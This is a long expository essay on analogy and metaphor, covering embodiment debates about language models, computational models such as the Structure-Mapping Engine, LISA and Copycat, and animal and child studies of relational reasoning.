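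"Defend" has probably had such a career. Its military sense may once have helped people think about argument, but a student who defends a thesis today can use a general meaning, to support something against challenge, without thinking about war. A speaker can still return to the mapping between war and argument by extending the metaphor, for example by saying that a thesis has no flank guard. So the phrases Lakoff and Johnson collected partly record comparisons that earlier speakers made. Like the shadow examples, this supports the modest form of reading (c) more than the view that people reason through those metaphors every time they speak.

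### Could a machine without a body have such metaphors?

Some critics of language models argue from the grounding claim. They say people understand abstract ideas through metaphors, and understand the sources of those metaphors because they have moved, pushed and felt warmth. A model that has learned only from text has done none of these things. In their view, it can use "prices rose" and "a warm welcome" in the right places, but it has only the words, so it only appears to grasp abstract ideas.

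The first step is the weakest, for the reasons Murphy and Pinker gave. The evidence that bodily metaphors shape abstract thought is reasonably good for duration and thin for most other concepts. Even for duration, the experiments show that space biases people's estimates, but they don't show that the concept itself rests on space.

The second step also has a difficulty, because many useful sources are not bodily. Nobody has felt a virus as such, and the people in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's survey knew about contagion and vaccines largely because others had told them. That was enough for them to infer what a city should do. Bodily familiarity with a source may also be too little. Gentner and Gentner's beginners had presumably handled water all their lives but often misjudged side-by-side tanks. Inferences depended on knowing how the parts of the source relate to each other, and people write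 a great deal of that down.

A defender of grounding can reply that knowledge of viruses must eventually rest on something people have perceived, or every word would be explained only by other words. This is a serious point about meaning, and the experiments on crime and time do not refute it. But it applies to all of a text-trained model's concepts, concrete ones like cups as well as abstract ones like justice, so it gives no special reason to think the model lacks metaphor. It also applies less to a system that learns from images and video, and even less to a robot that learns by moving things.

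If the grounding claim is weak, lacking a body does not settle whether a machine can make analogies, and researchers have to test whether a language model follows the relations in a metaphor or only its familiar wording. If the claim is strong, critics still have to show that a machine can't learn the structure of a metaphor from text. Casasanto and colleagues changed how English speakers estimated time by changing the phrases those speakers used, so at least some of that structure can pass from language into thought. A model could learn it from text and make the right inferences about a long night without having experienced one.

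## How does a mind work out an analogy, step by step?

Testing whether a machine follows the relations in a comparison requires an account of what following them involves. The most exact accounts are computer programs, because their builders had to specify every step. The Structure-Mapping Engine implements a theory of Gentner's by lining up two descriptions according to their relations. LISA, a neural network by Holyoak and the psychologist John Hummel, does something similar with a memory that holds only a few facts at a time. Copycat, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter, works out its own descriptions while it looks for the match. The builders of these programs disagree about which part of making an analogy is hard.

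### Facts written as relations

People judge an analogy by the relations it preserves, not by the number of features its items share. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, pointed out that 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, yet 3 : 6 :: 2 : 4 is no better an analogy than 3 : 6 :: 200 : 400, because only the relation "twice as great" matters.

To explain why some features matter in an analogy and others don't, Gentner wrote a person's knowledge as a set of short statements. YELLOW(sun) describes an attribute, and ATTRACTS(sun, planet) describes a relation. Some relations, which she called higher-order relations, connect whole statements. For example, CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)] means that the planet revolves around the sun because the sun attracts it.

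In Gentner's theory, people drop the attributes, and the relations they keep determine which objects go together. Gentner and Forbus illustrate this with "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." The two chases correspond, so Fido corresponds to Fluffy as the chaser, and Fluffy to Squeaky as the animal chased. Under this rule, called parallel connectivity, things that play the same role in corresponding relations must also correspond. Fluffy can't also correspond to itself, because a second rule, one-to-one correspondence, allows each element only one counterpart.

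These rules still leave too many relations. The sun is more massive than a planet and also hotter, but only the difference in mass helps to explain an atom. Gentner's answer is that mass belongs to a connected system. If the sun attracted a planet less strongly, the planet would move farther away, and if the planet were the more massive body, the sun would revolve around the planet. Physicists can write the whole system as one chain of equations:

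F = G × m(sun) × m(planet) / R² = m(planet) × a(planet) = m(sun) × a(sun)

F is the force, G a constant, m mass, R distance and a acceleration. The atom has a matching chain, with electric charge q and another constant k:

F = k × q(nucleus) × q(electron) / R² = m(electron) × a(electron) = m(nucleus) × a(nucleus)

Temperature appears in neither equation. Gentner proposed that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system, which she called systematicity. Hardly anyone who understands the comparison has the equations in mind, but she thought a vague sense that force, mass and motion are related would be enough.

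### The solar system and the atom

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program and ran it on the physicist Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. (Physicists have since given up the idea that electrons follow planet-like orbits.) The program receives two lists of statements, which look roughly like this:

| Solar system (source) | Atom (target) |
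|---|---|
| GREATER[mass(sun), mass(planet)] | GREATER[mass(nucleus), mass(electron)] |
| ATTRACTS(sun, planet) | ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron) |
| REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) | REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus) |
| CAUSE[greater mass and attraction, revolving] | missing |
| GREATER[temperature(sun), temperature(planet)] | missing |
| YELLOW(sun) | missing |

The program starts with local matches, pairing any two statements that use the same relation without checking whether the pairs agree with one another. It pairs mass with mass, attraction with attraction and revolving with revolving. It also pairs the sun's greater temperature with the nucleus's greater mass, because both statements use GREATER and the program lets one measurable quantity match another. It drops YELLOW(sun).

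Next, the program gathers the matches into clusters that obey the one-to-one and parallel rules. The matches for mass, attraction and revolving all pair the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, and the causal statement in the source ties them together, so they form one cluster. The temperature match has to form its own cluster, because the atom's only comparison of masses already has a counterpart in the first one.

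The program then scores the clusters. The numbers here are illustrative and simplify the 1989 rules. Each matched statement gets a score of 0.5 and adds 80 percent of that, or 0.4, to the score of each pair of objects it matches.

| | Mass cluster | Temperature cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Matched statements | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Sun with nucleus | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Planet with electron | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.4 |
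| Total | 3.9 | 1.3 |

In the published run, which used fuller descriptions and more elaborate arithmetic, the mass interpretation scored 6.03 and the temperature interpretation 4.04. An interpretation that matched the sun's mass with the electron's scored 1.87.

Passing scores downwards also favours depth. If two situations share four unconnected statements, each match scores 0.5, for a total of 2.0. If one of the four is instead a causal statement that links the other three, its match scores 0.5 and adds 0.4 to each of the others, for a total of 0.5 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.2. The program therefore gives connected systems a higher score without any rule about physics or causes.

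Finally, the program takes the best cluster, adds any others that fit, and looks for statements in the source that connect to the mapping but are missing from the target. It finds the causal statement, which the atom's list lacks, and replaces the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. It then infers that the nucleus's greater mass and its attraction cause the electron to revolve.

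This conclusion is only a guess, and a person or another program has to check it, because the program has no knowledge of physics. If the description of the solar system also gave gravity as the cause of the attraction, the same procedure would carry gravity over to the atom, where the attraction is electrical. But nobody has to tell the program in advance which facts matter. Falkenhainer and colleagues point out that if someone used the solar system to explain a home heating system, the program would select the facts about temperature.

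The program ranked stories as people did across five sets, though five is a small number and the researchers themselves had translated the stories into statements. In one set, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses. She offers him feathers for his arrows, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In a second story, a country called Zerdia sells computers to the neighbour that attacked it and receives a promise of peace. In a third, an eagle called Zerdia gives feathers to a sportsman, who shoots her anyway. People judged stories like the second to be sounder analogies to the first than stories like the third, and the program scored these two 22.4 and 16.8. When the researchers switched it to rules that count only surface matches, the eagle story scored 7.7 and the country story 6.4.

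Gentner and Forbus describe an experiment in which people judged metaphors such as "Some salesmen are bulldozers" and reversed versions such as "Some bulldozers are salesmen." When people had to answer within half a second, they found both directions equally comprehensible, although they rejected scrambled nonsense. With 1.6 seconds, they strongly preferred the normal direction. We would expect this if people first line up the two ideas and only then draw inferences from one to the other, as the program does. If they instead started with bulldozers and applied what they know to salesmen, we might expect order to matter even within half a second. However, a quick sense that two words go together would also not depend on their order, so the result fits the theory but doesn't establish it.

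### When the relations don't match

The program's strictest rule is that relations must be identical to match. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) give an example in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*. If one description contains LOUDER(Fred, Gina) and another contains BIGGER(Bruno, Peewee), the program finds nothing in common. But if someone rewrites them as GREATER[loudness(Fred), loudness(Gina)] and GREATER[size(Bruno), size(Peewee)], they match, and further parallels follow, such as the one between giving Gina a megaphone and giving Peewee stilts.

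Re-representation means redescribing a situation so that a match becomes visible. This can involve moving to a more general idea. Gentner and Forbus give the example of a dog that races around after a cat and a woman who repeatedly texts a man, both of which are cases of pursuing.

The solar system also has to be re-represented if the thinker takes the equations into account. There, mass both produces the force and determines how much each body accelerates. In the atom, charge produces the force and mass determines the acceleration. The correspondence therefore can't be one-to-one unless the thinker splits the sun's mass into two quantities, one that produces the force and one that determines the acceleration.

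Matching only identical relations keeps a comparison meaningful. Falkenhainer and colleagues tested a looser rule, letting almost any statement match any other, in a comparison between water flowing through a pipe and heat flowing from hot coffee to an ice cube. The program formed 74 local matches instead of 14 and combined them into 26 interpretations, four of which tied for best. One of its inferences was that the coffee's being liquid is greater than the diameter of the ice cube. A mind that matches only identical relations therefore needs a way to find good redescriptions when the relations differ.

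Children seem to learn how to work out analogies. Forbus and colleagues describe a study in which four-year-olds saw a pattern such as black-grey-black and had to choose whether big-little-big or big-big-little matched it. At first they did no better than chance. They improved after intensive practice with patterns of one kind, or after learning a word for the pattern, such as one for symmetry. The researchers suspect that young children store brightness and size in terms that have nothing in common, and that language gives them shared terms. Gentner likewise notes that learners are more likely to keep a general pattern as a schema when it has a label.

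### Similarity, structure and purpose

Holyoak and Thagard treat the rules of analogy as pressures that a good mapping balances. Under the pressure of similarity, people match elements and relations that are alike. Under the pressure of structure, they prefer matches that are one-to-one and parallel. Under the pressure of purpose, they prefer matches that bear on what they are trying to do. Someone who compares plumbing with a circuit to find a fault will care about breaks and blockages, while someone working out a bill will care about how much flows past the meter. None of the three pressures is absolute, so a strong purpose can make up for an untidy structure.

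Gentner's group holds that a person's goals affect which source comes to mind and how the person uses the result, but not the mapping itself. Falkenhainer and colleagues argued against an earlier account of Holyoak's in which goals drove the whole process. They pointed out that comparisons often reveal similarities unrelated to the thinker's goals. That objection is weaker against a theory in which purpose is only one of three pressures.

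The two approaches also handle conflicts between looks and roles differently. Forbus and colleagues describe two pictures, one of a robot repairing something and one of a person repairing a robot. People may match the two robots or the two repairers, but they don't mix the two kinds of match. The Structure-Mapping Engine produces both interpretations and usually ranks the one based on roles higher. Holyoak and Thagard's program, ACME, let rival pairings compete until a single answer emerged, and Forbus and colleagues report that its answer to such problems mixed the two kinds of match.

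Hummel and Holyoak's LISA, first published in 1997, keeps the three constraints but, unlike the Structure-Mapping Engine, also accounts for the fact that people can hold only a little in mind at once. LISA represents each concept as a pattern of activity across many units shared with other concepts, so the sun and the nucleus might both use a unit for "central". This makes partial likeness easy to detect, but if the units for the sun, the planet, attracting and being attracted are all active together, the pattern doesn't record which body attracts the other.

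LISA represents a relation as a set of roles bound to the things that fill them, and it uses timing to keep the bindings apart. To represent the sun attracting a planet, the units for the role of attractor fire together with the units for the sun. Then the units for the role of thing attracted fire together with the units for the planet, and the two groups keep alternating.

The same rhythm produces the mapping. When the group for "sun as attractor" fires, the shared units also excite the attractor role in the description of the atom, and through it the nucleus. LISA then strengthens a connection between the sun and the nucleus because both were active at the same time. After several statements have activated the two together, the connection is strong, and LISA can use it to build a missing statement about the atom.

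Only a few groups can take turns before their firing runs together. Hummel and Holyoak put the limit at about four to six role bindings, which is enough for two or three simple statements. LISA therefore has to work through a large analogy in pieces, and what it maps first affects the rest. Experiments with people support such a limit. Waltz and colleagues (2000) gave people pictures with a conflict like the one with the robots, and made some of them keep other material in mind while they matched. Those people matched by looks more often and by role less often.

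Gentner and Forbus object that LISA picks a structure in one situation and projects it onto the other, whereas their program lines up the two situations before it selects what to project. They think lining them up first explains how a child who compares two things can see a pattern not seen in either one alone. Both accounts may be partly right, since a mind could line up two situations and still hold only a few statements at a time.

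### Copycat and the end of the alphabet

The Structure-Mapping Engine and LISA start from descriptions that a researcher has already written as relations, while Copycat starts with letters. In one of its puzzles, abc becomes abd, and Copycat has to work out what xyz becomes. Replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, which turns ijk into ijl, fails here because z has no next letter.

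| Answer | Rule | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| xyd | Replace the last letter with d | Reads the change literally and ignores that d follows c |
| xya | Replace the last letter with the next one, and go from z back to a | Treats the alphabet as a circle, which the puzzle does not mention |
| wyz | Replace the first letter with the one before it | Sees xyz as abc in mirror image |

The answer wyz takes the most explaining. Read from left to right, abc starts at the beginning of the alphabet and moves forward one letter at a time. Read from right to left, xyz starts at the end and moves backward. If a corresponds to z, then left corresponds to right, and "next letter" to "previous letter". So "replace the rightmost letter with the next letter" becomes "replace the leftmost letter with the previous letter", which turns x into w. A solver who reverses left and right but forgets to reverse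 "next" gets yyz, which most people find worse than wyz.

Copycat looks for such descriptions with codelets, small pieces of code that each do one job. One codelet may detect that b follows a, another may tentatively match c with z, and another may break up a grouping that isn't helping. The program keeps choosing codelets at random, with better odds for the more promising ones, so many partial interpretations develop side by side.

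The Slipnet is a network of concepts such as "first", "last", "successor", "predecessor" and "opposite". The links between concepts determine how easily one can replace another when the program compares two strings. When the program finds an example of a concept, that concept becomes more active, and the activity spreads to its neighbours. Each concept also has a depth, and deeper concepts are harder to replace.

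Temperature measures how badly the current ideas fit together. It starts high, which makes the program's choices close to random. As a consistent description takes shape, the temperature falls and the program settles on that description. If the program gets stuck, the temperature can rise again, which lets codelets dismantle what they have built.

On the way to wyz, Copycat may first describe xyz as a string that runs forward from left to right, then try and fail to find a successor for z. The temperature rises, and Copycat begins to break up this description. The failure at z activates the concept "last", and the activation spreads to "first". A codelet then proposes matching a, the first letter of the alphabet, with z, the last. Once that match is made, the other reversals follow. In Mitchell's tests, Copycat gave xyd far more often than wyz but ended at a lower temperature when it found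 wyz, so it rated the rarer answer higher. It never answered xya, because its builders gave it no link from z back to a.

No logical rule makes wyz correct. It is better than xyd only because it preserves more of what links abc to abd, while xyd keeps one literal detail. According to Forbus and colleagues, Hofstadter considered the path to wyz "very similar, on an abstract level" to a conceptual revolution in science. That comparison overstates what the program did, because a scientist in a revolution has to find connections that nobody has prepared, whereas Copycat's builders had already linked every pair of concepts it needed to swap. Still, Copycat can change its description of a problem when a first attempt fails, which the Structure-Mapping Engine cannot do without help.

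### The dispute over hand-written descriptions

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) had already made Hofstadter's complaint that theories of analogy begin too late, directing it at programs like the Structure-Mapping Engine. People can perceive one situation in many ways, depending on context, but a program that receives a finished description never has to choose among them. SUNY Oswego's course notes quote the paper's objection that researchers had designed the program's inputs "in just the right way for the analogy to be made". In the table of statements about the sun and the atom, for example, somebody had already decided to use ATTRACTS for both gravity and electricity. Rutherford's insight arguably lay in that decision, and the program only had to match identical words.

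Chalmers and colleagues argued that a model of mapping cannot safely assume that another part of the mind supplies the descriptions, because the right description of a situation depends on what one compares it with. They concluded that perceiving and mapping are inseparable "even in principle".

Forbus and colleagues accept that perception and comparison affect each other but deny that this makes them one process. In their example, people who saw an ambiguous figure next to one with three prongs said that both had three, while people who saw it next to one with four prongs said that both had four. Forbus and colleagues explain this as two processes taking turns, although the comparison changed what people saw, which seems to support Chalmers and colleagues. People might first see only some bumps of different sizes, then get a likely count from the comparison, then look again to decide whether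 to treat the smallest bump as a prong. Forbus and colleagues note that the lungs and the heart also depend on each other, and biologists have learned a great deal by studying them separately.

One working example is PHINEAS, a program that Brian Falkenhainer built around the Structure-Mapping Engine. PHINEAS received a description of the temperatures when someone drops a hot brick into cold water. It had no theory of heat, so it searched its stored cases and found water flowing between two containers until the pressures were equal. The engine matched pressure with temperature. PHINEAS then carried over the theory of liquid flow and made up a new process that amounts to heat flow. This process needed something to act as the pipe, because the brick case had no pipe. PHINEAS found in its general knowledge that an object in a liquid is in contact with it, and used that contact as the path. It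 then ran a simulation to check that the new theory produced the observed temperatures.

PHINEAS built up its description of heat through repeated rounds of mapping and reasoning. It is good evidence against the claim that mapping can't be separated, even in principle, from building the description. Falkenhainer and colleagues described PHINEAS in 1989, in a paper that Chalmers and colleagues cited.

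Forbus and colleagues then made the same complaint about hand-coding against Copycat, because its builders had chosen which concepts could replace which, how easily, and how deep each concept was. Burns (1995), in a review of Hofstadter's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, mentioned a similar potential criticism, that the designer writes the codelets in advance. Forbus and colleagues counted 26 kinds of relation in Copycat and 174 in PHINEAS. In one sample problem from each, they counted 15 relations for Copycat and 88 for PHINEAS.

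They also proposed a puzzle that Copycat could not solve. If abc becomes abd, does "Mercury, Venus, Earth" become "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter"? A program that knows the order of the alphabet and the distances of the planets from the sun can match the two orders and choose Mars. Copycat could do so only if its builders had linked them beforehand.

Forbus and colleagues have the better argument on whether mapping is a separate process. But both sides relied on hand-coding, since neither had a program that invented its own vocabulary. PHINEAS's builders wrote its physical theories and gave it a vocabulary of flows, quantities and paths general enough to suit heat as well as water. Later work from Gentner and Forbus's group has reduced hand-coding. They report that for two decades the engine's inputs have come mostly from other programs. One of these, CogSketch, turns drawings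 into relations such as "above" and "inside", and a model built on it scored at the 61st percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices. Even so, CogSketch's designers chose which relations it could find.

### Systems that learn their own descriptions

A modern neural network forms its own vocabulary, in a sense. No one writes ATTRACTS into a language model, so researchers can't have tailored its descriptions to one analogy. This answers the complaint of Chalmers and colleagues, but it also means nobody knows in advance whether the descriptions contain relations at all.

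A network that only activates the concepts "sun", "planet" and "attracts" has lost the information about which body does the attracting, so it can't follow a mapping that depends on roles. LISA shows that a neural network can keep this information by binding roles to fillers, but Hummel and Holyoak designed its binding by hand. A trained network would have to learn some equivalent.

Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017), in *Representation and Computation in Cognitive Models*, doubted that learned patterns of numbers could be enough, arguing that human thought needs explicit relations. They cited a study in which seven-month-old infants learned a grammar-like pattern from 16 examples, each heard three times. A program based on analogy learned a structural pattern from the same number of examples, while the neural networks in the comparison needed vastly more. This is strong evidence that those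 networks learned inefficiently, but weaker evidence about what a very large network can represent after training. By December 2025, Gentner and Forbus were more cautious, calling it an open question whether generative AI can process analogies without help from a symbolic system.

*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) rates programs on whether they implement one-to-one mapping, parallel connectivity, systematicity and the projection of new inferences. On this part of the rating, a program gets credit for having these mechanisms, not for good answers alone. The criteria are easy to apply to the Structure-Mapping Engine, whose code enforces the rules, but harder to apply to a trained network. A network might follow the rules without anyone having built them in, or might break them only on problems that nobody has tried.

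The older dispute also affects test design. Suppose a researcher tells a language model that the sun attracts the planets and the nucleus attracts the electrons, then asks what in the atom corresponds to the sun. The researcher has already done the re-representation by using the same verb twice, and the model could answer by matching words. If the researcher writes instead that planets can't escape the sun's gravity and that opposite charges hold an electron near the nucleus, the model has to find the common relation itself.

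## Is analogy what sets human intelligence apart from that of other animals?

Like a language model, an animal can pick the right answer without grasping the relation that makes it right. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued that this explains the apparent cases of analogy in other species. They rejected Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ only in degree. They accepted that animals learn a great deal about relations they can perceive, such as one thing being larger than another, but argued that only humans reason about the roles within a relation, match relations that look nothing alike, or infer hidden causes such as forces and other people's thoughts.

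### Responding to a relation and thinking about it

*Mental Leaps* (Holyoak and Thagard, 1995) describes a 1954 experiment that tested whether rats could learn a relation between two cards. Each rat faced two grey cards, one above the other. It got food for jumping right if the top card was the lighter one, and for jumping left if the top card was the darker one. In training, the bottom card was always the same middle grey, so a light grey card always meant "right". The researchers then put the light grey card at the bottom and the middle grey card above it. A rat that had learned "light grey means right" would now jump right, and a rat that had learned the relation would jump left. The rats followed the relation on 74 percent of these trials, but this doesn't show that they could think about the relation or use it anywhere else.

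Penn and colleagues set a stricter standard for analogy, which requires the thinker to keep track of who fills which role, as LISA does by timing. In "John loves Mary", for example, the thinker has to track who is the lover and who is loved. Judging that two things are the same doesn't meet this standard, because there are no different roles to track.

Holyoak has since developed the contrast into a theory of two kinds of system, partly with the psychologist Hongjing Lu. He sets it out in *The Human Edge* (2025) and summarised it for The MIT Press Reader. In this theory, humans share several Early Systems with other species. Each evolved for a limited domain, such as cause and effect or what others are thinking, and infants already have them. The Late System can handle relations in any domain. It appears at about age three, develops until adulthood, and seems to exist only in humans.

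This theory can account for both the infants who pick out a shared relation and the rats, since an Early System could be responsible in each case. That is a weakness, because a defender can credit any success by a baby or an animal to an Early System after the fact. To test the theory, researchers need a task that no specialised system could pass.

### Matching one pair with another

Researchers have most often tested animals for analogy with a task called relational match-to-sample. In the ordinary matching task, an experimenter shows an animal a sample, such as an apple, and offers a choice between another apple and a shoe. The relational version replaces each object with a pair. If the sample is two apples, the choices might be two hammers or a shoe with a flower. Neither choice contains an apple, so looking for the same object doesn't help. The hammers are correct because they match each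 other, as the apples do. If the sample is a bottle and a bell, the shoe and the flower are correct.

Holyoak and Thagard think that a solver has to go through these steps:

1. Represent the fact that the two things in the sample are the same (or different).
2. Hold that fact in mind while looking at the choices.
3. Work out whether the things in each choice pair are the same or different.
4. Choose the pair whose relation matches the sample's.

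The first animal to succeed was Sarah, a chimpanzee who spent 19 of her first 20 years in the laboratory of the psychologist David Premack. From about age five, she had lessons five days a week in arranging plastic tokens that stood for words, including "same". She then solved the pair problems without any special reward for correct choices. Two younger chimpanzees with token training also succeeded, while four similar ones without it failed. Premack concluded that the training mattered, although he never claimed the tokens amounted to a human language.

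Later results showed that some animals can learn the task without symbol training. In *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons*, Fagot and Thompson (2011) tried to teach it to 29 baboons that had never learned symbols. Six learned it, and five of the six could then do it with new shapes. They succeeded even when the wrong pair shared a shape with the sample, which could have misled them. The baboons could still do the task a year later.

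In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) tested two hooded crows that had been trained to match cards by colour, shape or number of items, but not by relation. The crows then saw cards with pairs of figures, and on a quarter of the trials they could choose correctly only by matching the relation between the figures. Food lay under both cards on those trials, so the crows could not learn the answer from the reward. In the first session with each kind of pair, one crow averaged 75 percent on these trials and the other 81 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Over eight sessions, their scores ranged from 61 percent (one bird matching colours) to 77 percent (the other matching shapes).

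### Sameness as a matter of degree

Penn and colleagues objected that an animal could pass every such test without comparing relations. It could judge how much variety each display contains and pick the choice with about as much variety as the sample. One measure of variety is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of the display that each distinct picture takes up, and the sum runs over all the distinct pictures.

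| Display | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 16 identical pictures | 0 |
| 2 identical pictures | 0 |
| 2 different pictures | 1 |
| 16 different pictures | 4 |

In *Discriminating the relation between relations*, Fagot, Wasserman and Young (2001) trained two baboons to match displays of 16 pictures, then cut the sample to two pictures. This made no difference when the two pictures were identical, but when they differed, the baboons' accuracy fell to chance. Entropy predicts this difficulty, because two different pictures have an entropy of 1, which is closer to that of the wrong choice (0) than to that of the right one (4). Two people given the same task were hardly affected.

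That is good evidence about those two baboons, but it doesn't directly apply to animals that pass with pairs throughout. When there are only two items, no variety means they are identical, so the variety rule and a concept of sameness always give the same answer. *Contribution of Working Memory Processes to Relational Matching-to-Sample Performance in Baboons* tested ten baboons under different memory loads to try to separate the possible strategies, and concluded that the baboons process both the items and the abstract relation.

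Penn and colleagues make a better point about transfer. In one study, baboons that could already judge whether two objects looked the same, and sort objects into food and non-food, had to learn to call two foods "same". They needed an average of 14,576 more trials to get 80 percent of new pairs right. An animal with a general idea of sameness should not need that many. The crows did better, moving from matching one card with another to noticing sameness within a card. But we can't rule out that they used the variety rule, and Smirnova and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that crows process the task as humans do.

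### The evidence for fuller analogies

Sameness has no separate roles, so even a perfect score on the matching task would not meet Penn and colleagues' standard. They think the only evidence that might meet it is a 1981 study of Sarah. When she was shown a lock and a key, and then a closed can, she chose a can opener over a paintbrush. When she was shown a marked sheet of paper and a pencil, and then the same can, she chose the paintbrush. Association with the can alone cannot explain both choices.

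Sarah also solved analogies with geometric figures, but later tests showed that she had been counting differences. She treated a change in colour and shape as equivalent to a change in size and filling because each involved two features. Nobody has run comparable checks on her analogies about tools, and no other animal has repeated them. Penn and colleagues add that the 1981 researchers acknowledged a simpler explanation for one of their two tool experiments. In the other, Sarah only had to label two pairs as "same" or "different", using objects she had handled many times before. One chimpanzee's success is weak evidence that the species can reason by analogy, though it is also a poor reason to deny that it could.

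Tests with hidden food gave similar results. Seven chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide a miniature drink can in a scale model of their enclosure, and then looked for the real can. Six beat chance when the hiding places looked like their miniatures. When all the hiding places looked alike and only position could help, two of the seven beat chance. The hiding places never moved between experiments, so those two may have learned which spot in the model matched which spot in the enclosure.

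Gentner gives more weight to a study in which apes and children had to use the matching position in another row of containers to find a reward. Gorillas, orangutans and three-year-olds succeeded only when something like a tube physically connected the matching containers. Chimpanzees, bonobos and four-year-olds needed only a visual link, which suggests they were mapping one arrangement onto the other.

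Some results since 2008 go further than Penn and colleagues would have expected. *Chimpanzees process structural isomorphisms across sensory modalities* (Ravignani and Sonnweber, 2017) tested chimpanzees that had learned to choose symmetrical patterns on a touchscreen. They took longer to choose them after hearing an asymmetrical series of sounds, although nobody had taught them to connect the two. A sight and a sound don't resemble each other, so this is a match of structure, but a delay is weak evidence of reasoning. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) found that chimpanzees who learned what was in one cup adjusted their choice about the other. The evidence that apes can infer hidden causes is weaker. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring* tested whether apes could work out that a partly hidden breadstick was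 broken, and only one of 12 passed the first experiment.

### How children come to match relations

Children don't begin with adult abilities either. Three-year-olds choose at random in the matching task with pairs, and young children often match objects where adults would match relations. Psychologists call the later change from matching objects to matching relations the "relational shift."

Holyoak's group showed that children's ability to use analogies keeps developing for years. Children heard a story about a genie who rolls up his magic carpet and sends jewels through it from one bottle to another. They then had to move balls between two bowls that were too far apart to reach, using objects that included a large sheet of paper. One four-year-old rolled the paper into a tube without a hint. Children aged 10 to 12 almost always found the solution, at least after a hint.

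Knowledge explains part of the shift. Preschool children recognise that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, because they know about both. Penn and colleagues report that such reasoning appears anywhere between the ages of two and five, depending on the domain and how complex the task is. An ability that depends on knowledge should develop unevenly like this. Holyoak can reply that the Late System needs knowledge to work on but does not supply it.

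Matching by role also takes memory and self-control, because a child has to keep a relation in mind and resist choosing an object that only looks similar. In an experiment by Waltz and colleagues, adults matched by looks more often when they had other things to remember. This suggests that some of children's errors come from limited capacity, and that a child may understand the relation and still choose the look-alike.

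Hearing relational words can help children within minutes. Three-year-olds do much better on the matching task if the experimenter labels the pairs with a familiar word, such as "double", or even an invented one. In another study, preschoolers who heard the words "top", "middle" and "bottom" were better at finding corresponding places in two three-level arrays, and the advantage lasted for days without further use of the words.

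Gentner explains these results with a loop between language and analogy. A child hears one word applied to two different situations and compares them to find out why. Through the comparison, the child notices a shared relation and stores it under the word. The stored relation makes further comparisons easier, including those needed to learn more words. This could account for much of the gap between humans and apes without assuming a separate cognitive system in humans, since apes start with some relational ability but grow up without relational words. It also fits Premack's finding that chimpanzees with a token for "same" did better at matching pairs.

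Penn and colleagues think the gap has a deeper cause than language. They point out that deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign invent gestures, and that people who have lost their speech through brain damage can still reason about relations. But people who learned relations through language may still understand them after losing it. The deaf children are a better test, and the evidence from them favours Gentner. In Turkey, her group found that such children seemed to have no consistent gestures for spatial relations. They did substantially worse on the three-level task than hearing children who had matched them on a simpler spatial task. Since these children also miss much of what others learn from conversation, the study can't separate the effect of lacking relational words from the effect of having less information.

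### Other candidates for the human difference

Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch proposed in 2002 that recursion is the only uniquely human part of the language faculty. Recursion means putting a structure inside another of the same kind, as in "the dog that chased the cat that caught the mouse". It explains how people can produce unlimited sentences from a limited vocabulary. It may also be part of analogy, because a statement such as CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)] contains other statements. But recursion alone is not enough for someone to see that an atom resembles a solar system. Hauser and colleagues also held that the rest of the system connecting language to thought differs from that of animals only in degree, which Penn and colleagues deny.

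The psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasises shared intentions, the ability to pursue a goal together while each person knows that the other is pursuing it too. He and Hannes Rakoczy suggested that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills much like those of other apes. In 2007, Tomasello's group gave a long series of tests to two-and-a-half-year-olds, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and causes, but much better on social learning and communication. These results are strong evidence for an early social difference, but weaker evidence about analogy, because the children were younger than the age at which Holyoak thinks the Late System appears.

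The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that the human advantage over other animals lies more in groups than in individuals. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he writes that people copy skilled and successful others so faithfully that know-how accumulates over generations, beyond what anyone could have invented alone. His examples include European explorers whose general intelligence did not keep them from starving where local people lived well. In central Australia in 1861, members of one expedition ate a fern called nardoo without preparing it as Aboriginal people did, and grew weaker. The theory explains technology well, and culture also supplies many of the sources people use in analogies, such as plumbing. It has more trouble explaining how children solve problems that nobody has shown them how to solve, which is where analogy should help.

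The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues argue that humans describe what they see as short programs in an internal mental language. A square, for instance, could be "draw a side, turn a right angle, and do this four times". In a 2021 experiment, people, including young children and adults without schooling, found an odd shape more easily among squares and other regular figures than among irregular ones. Baboons that had learned the task showed no such advantage. Few other experiments compare humans and monkeys on the same task, but this one covers only geometric figures. Figures drawn by the same program share a structure, so comparing programs might be a way of making analogies.

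### Why the accounts are hard to rank

The theories overlap more than they seem to. Holyoak names thinking about relations, using language and understanding other minds as three capacities that set humans apart. He says that they support one another but depend on different pathways in the brain. Evidence for Tomasello's theory therefore counts against Holyoak's only if Holyoak also claims that the other two capacities follow from thinking about relations.

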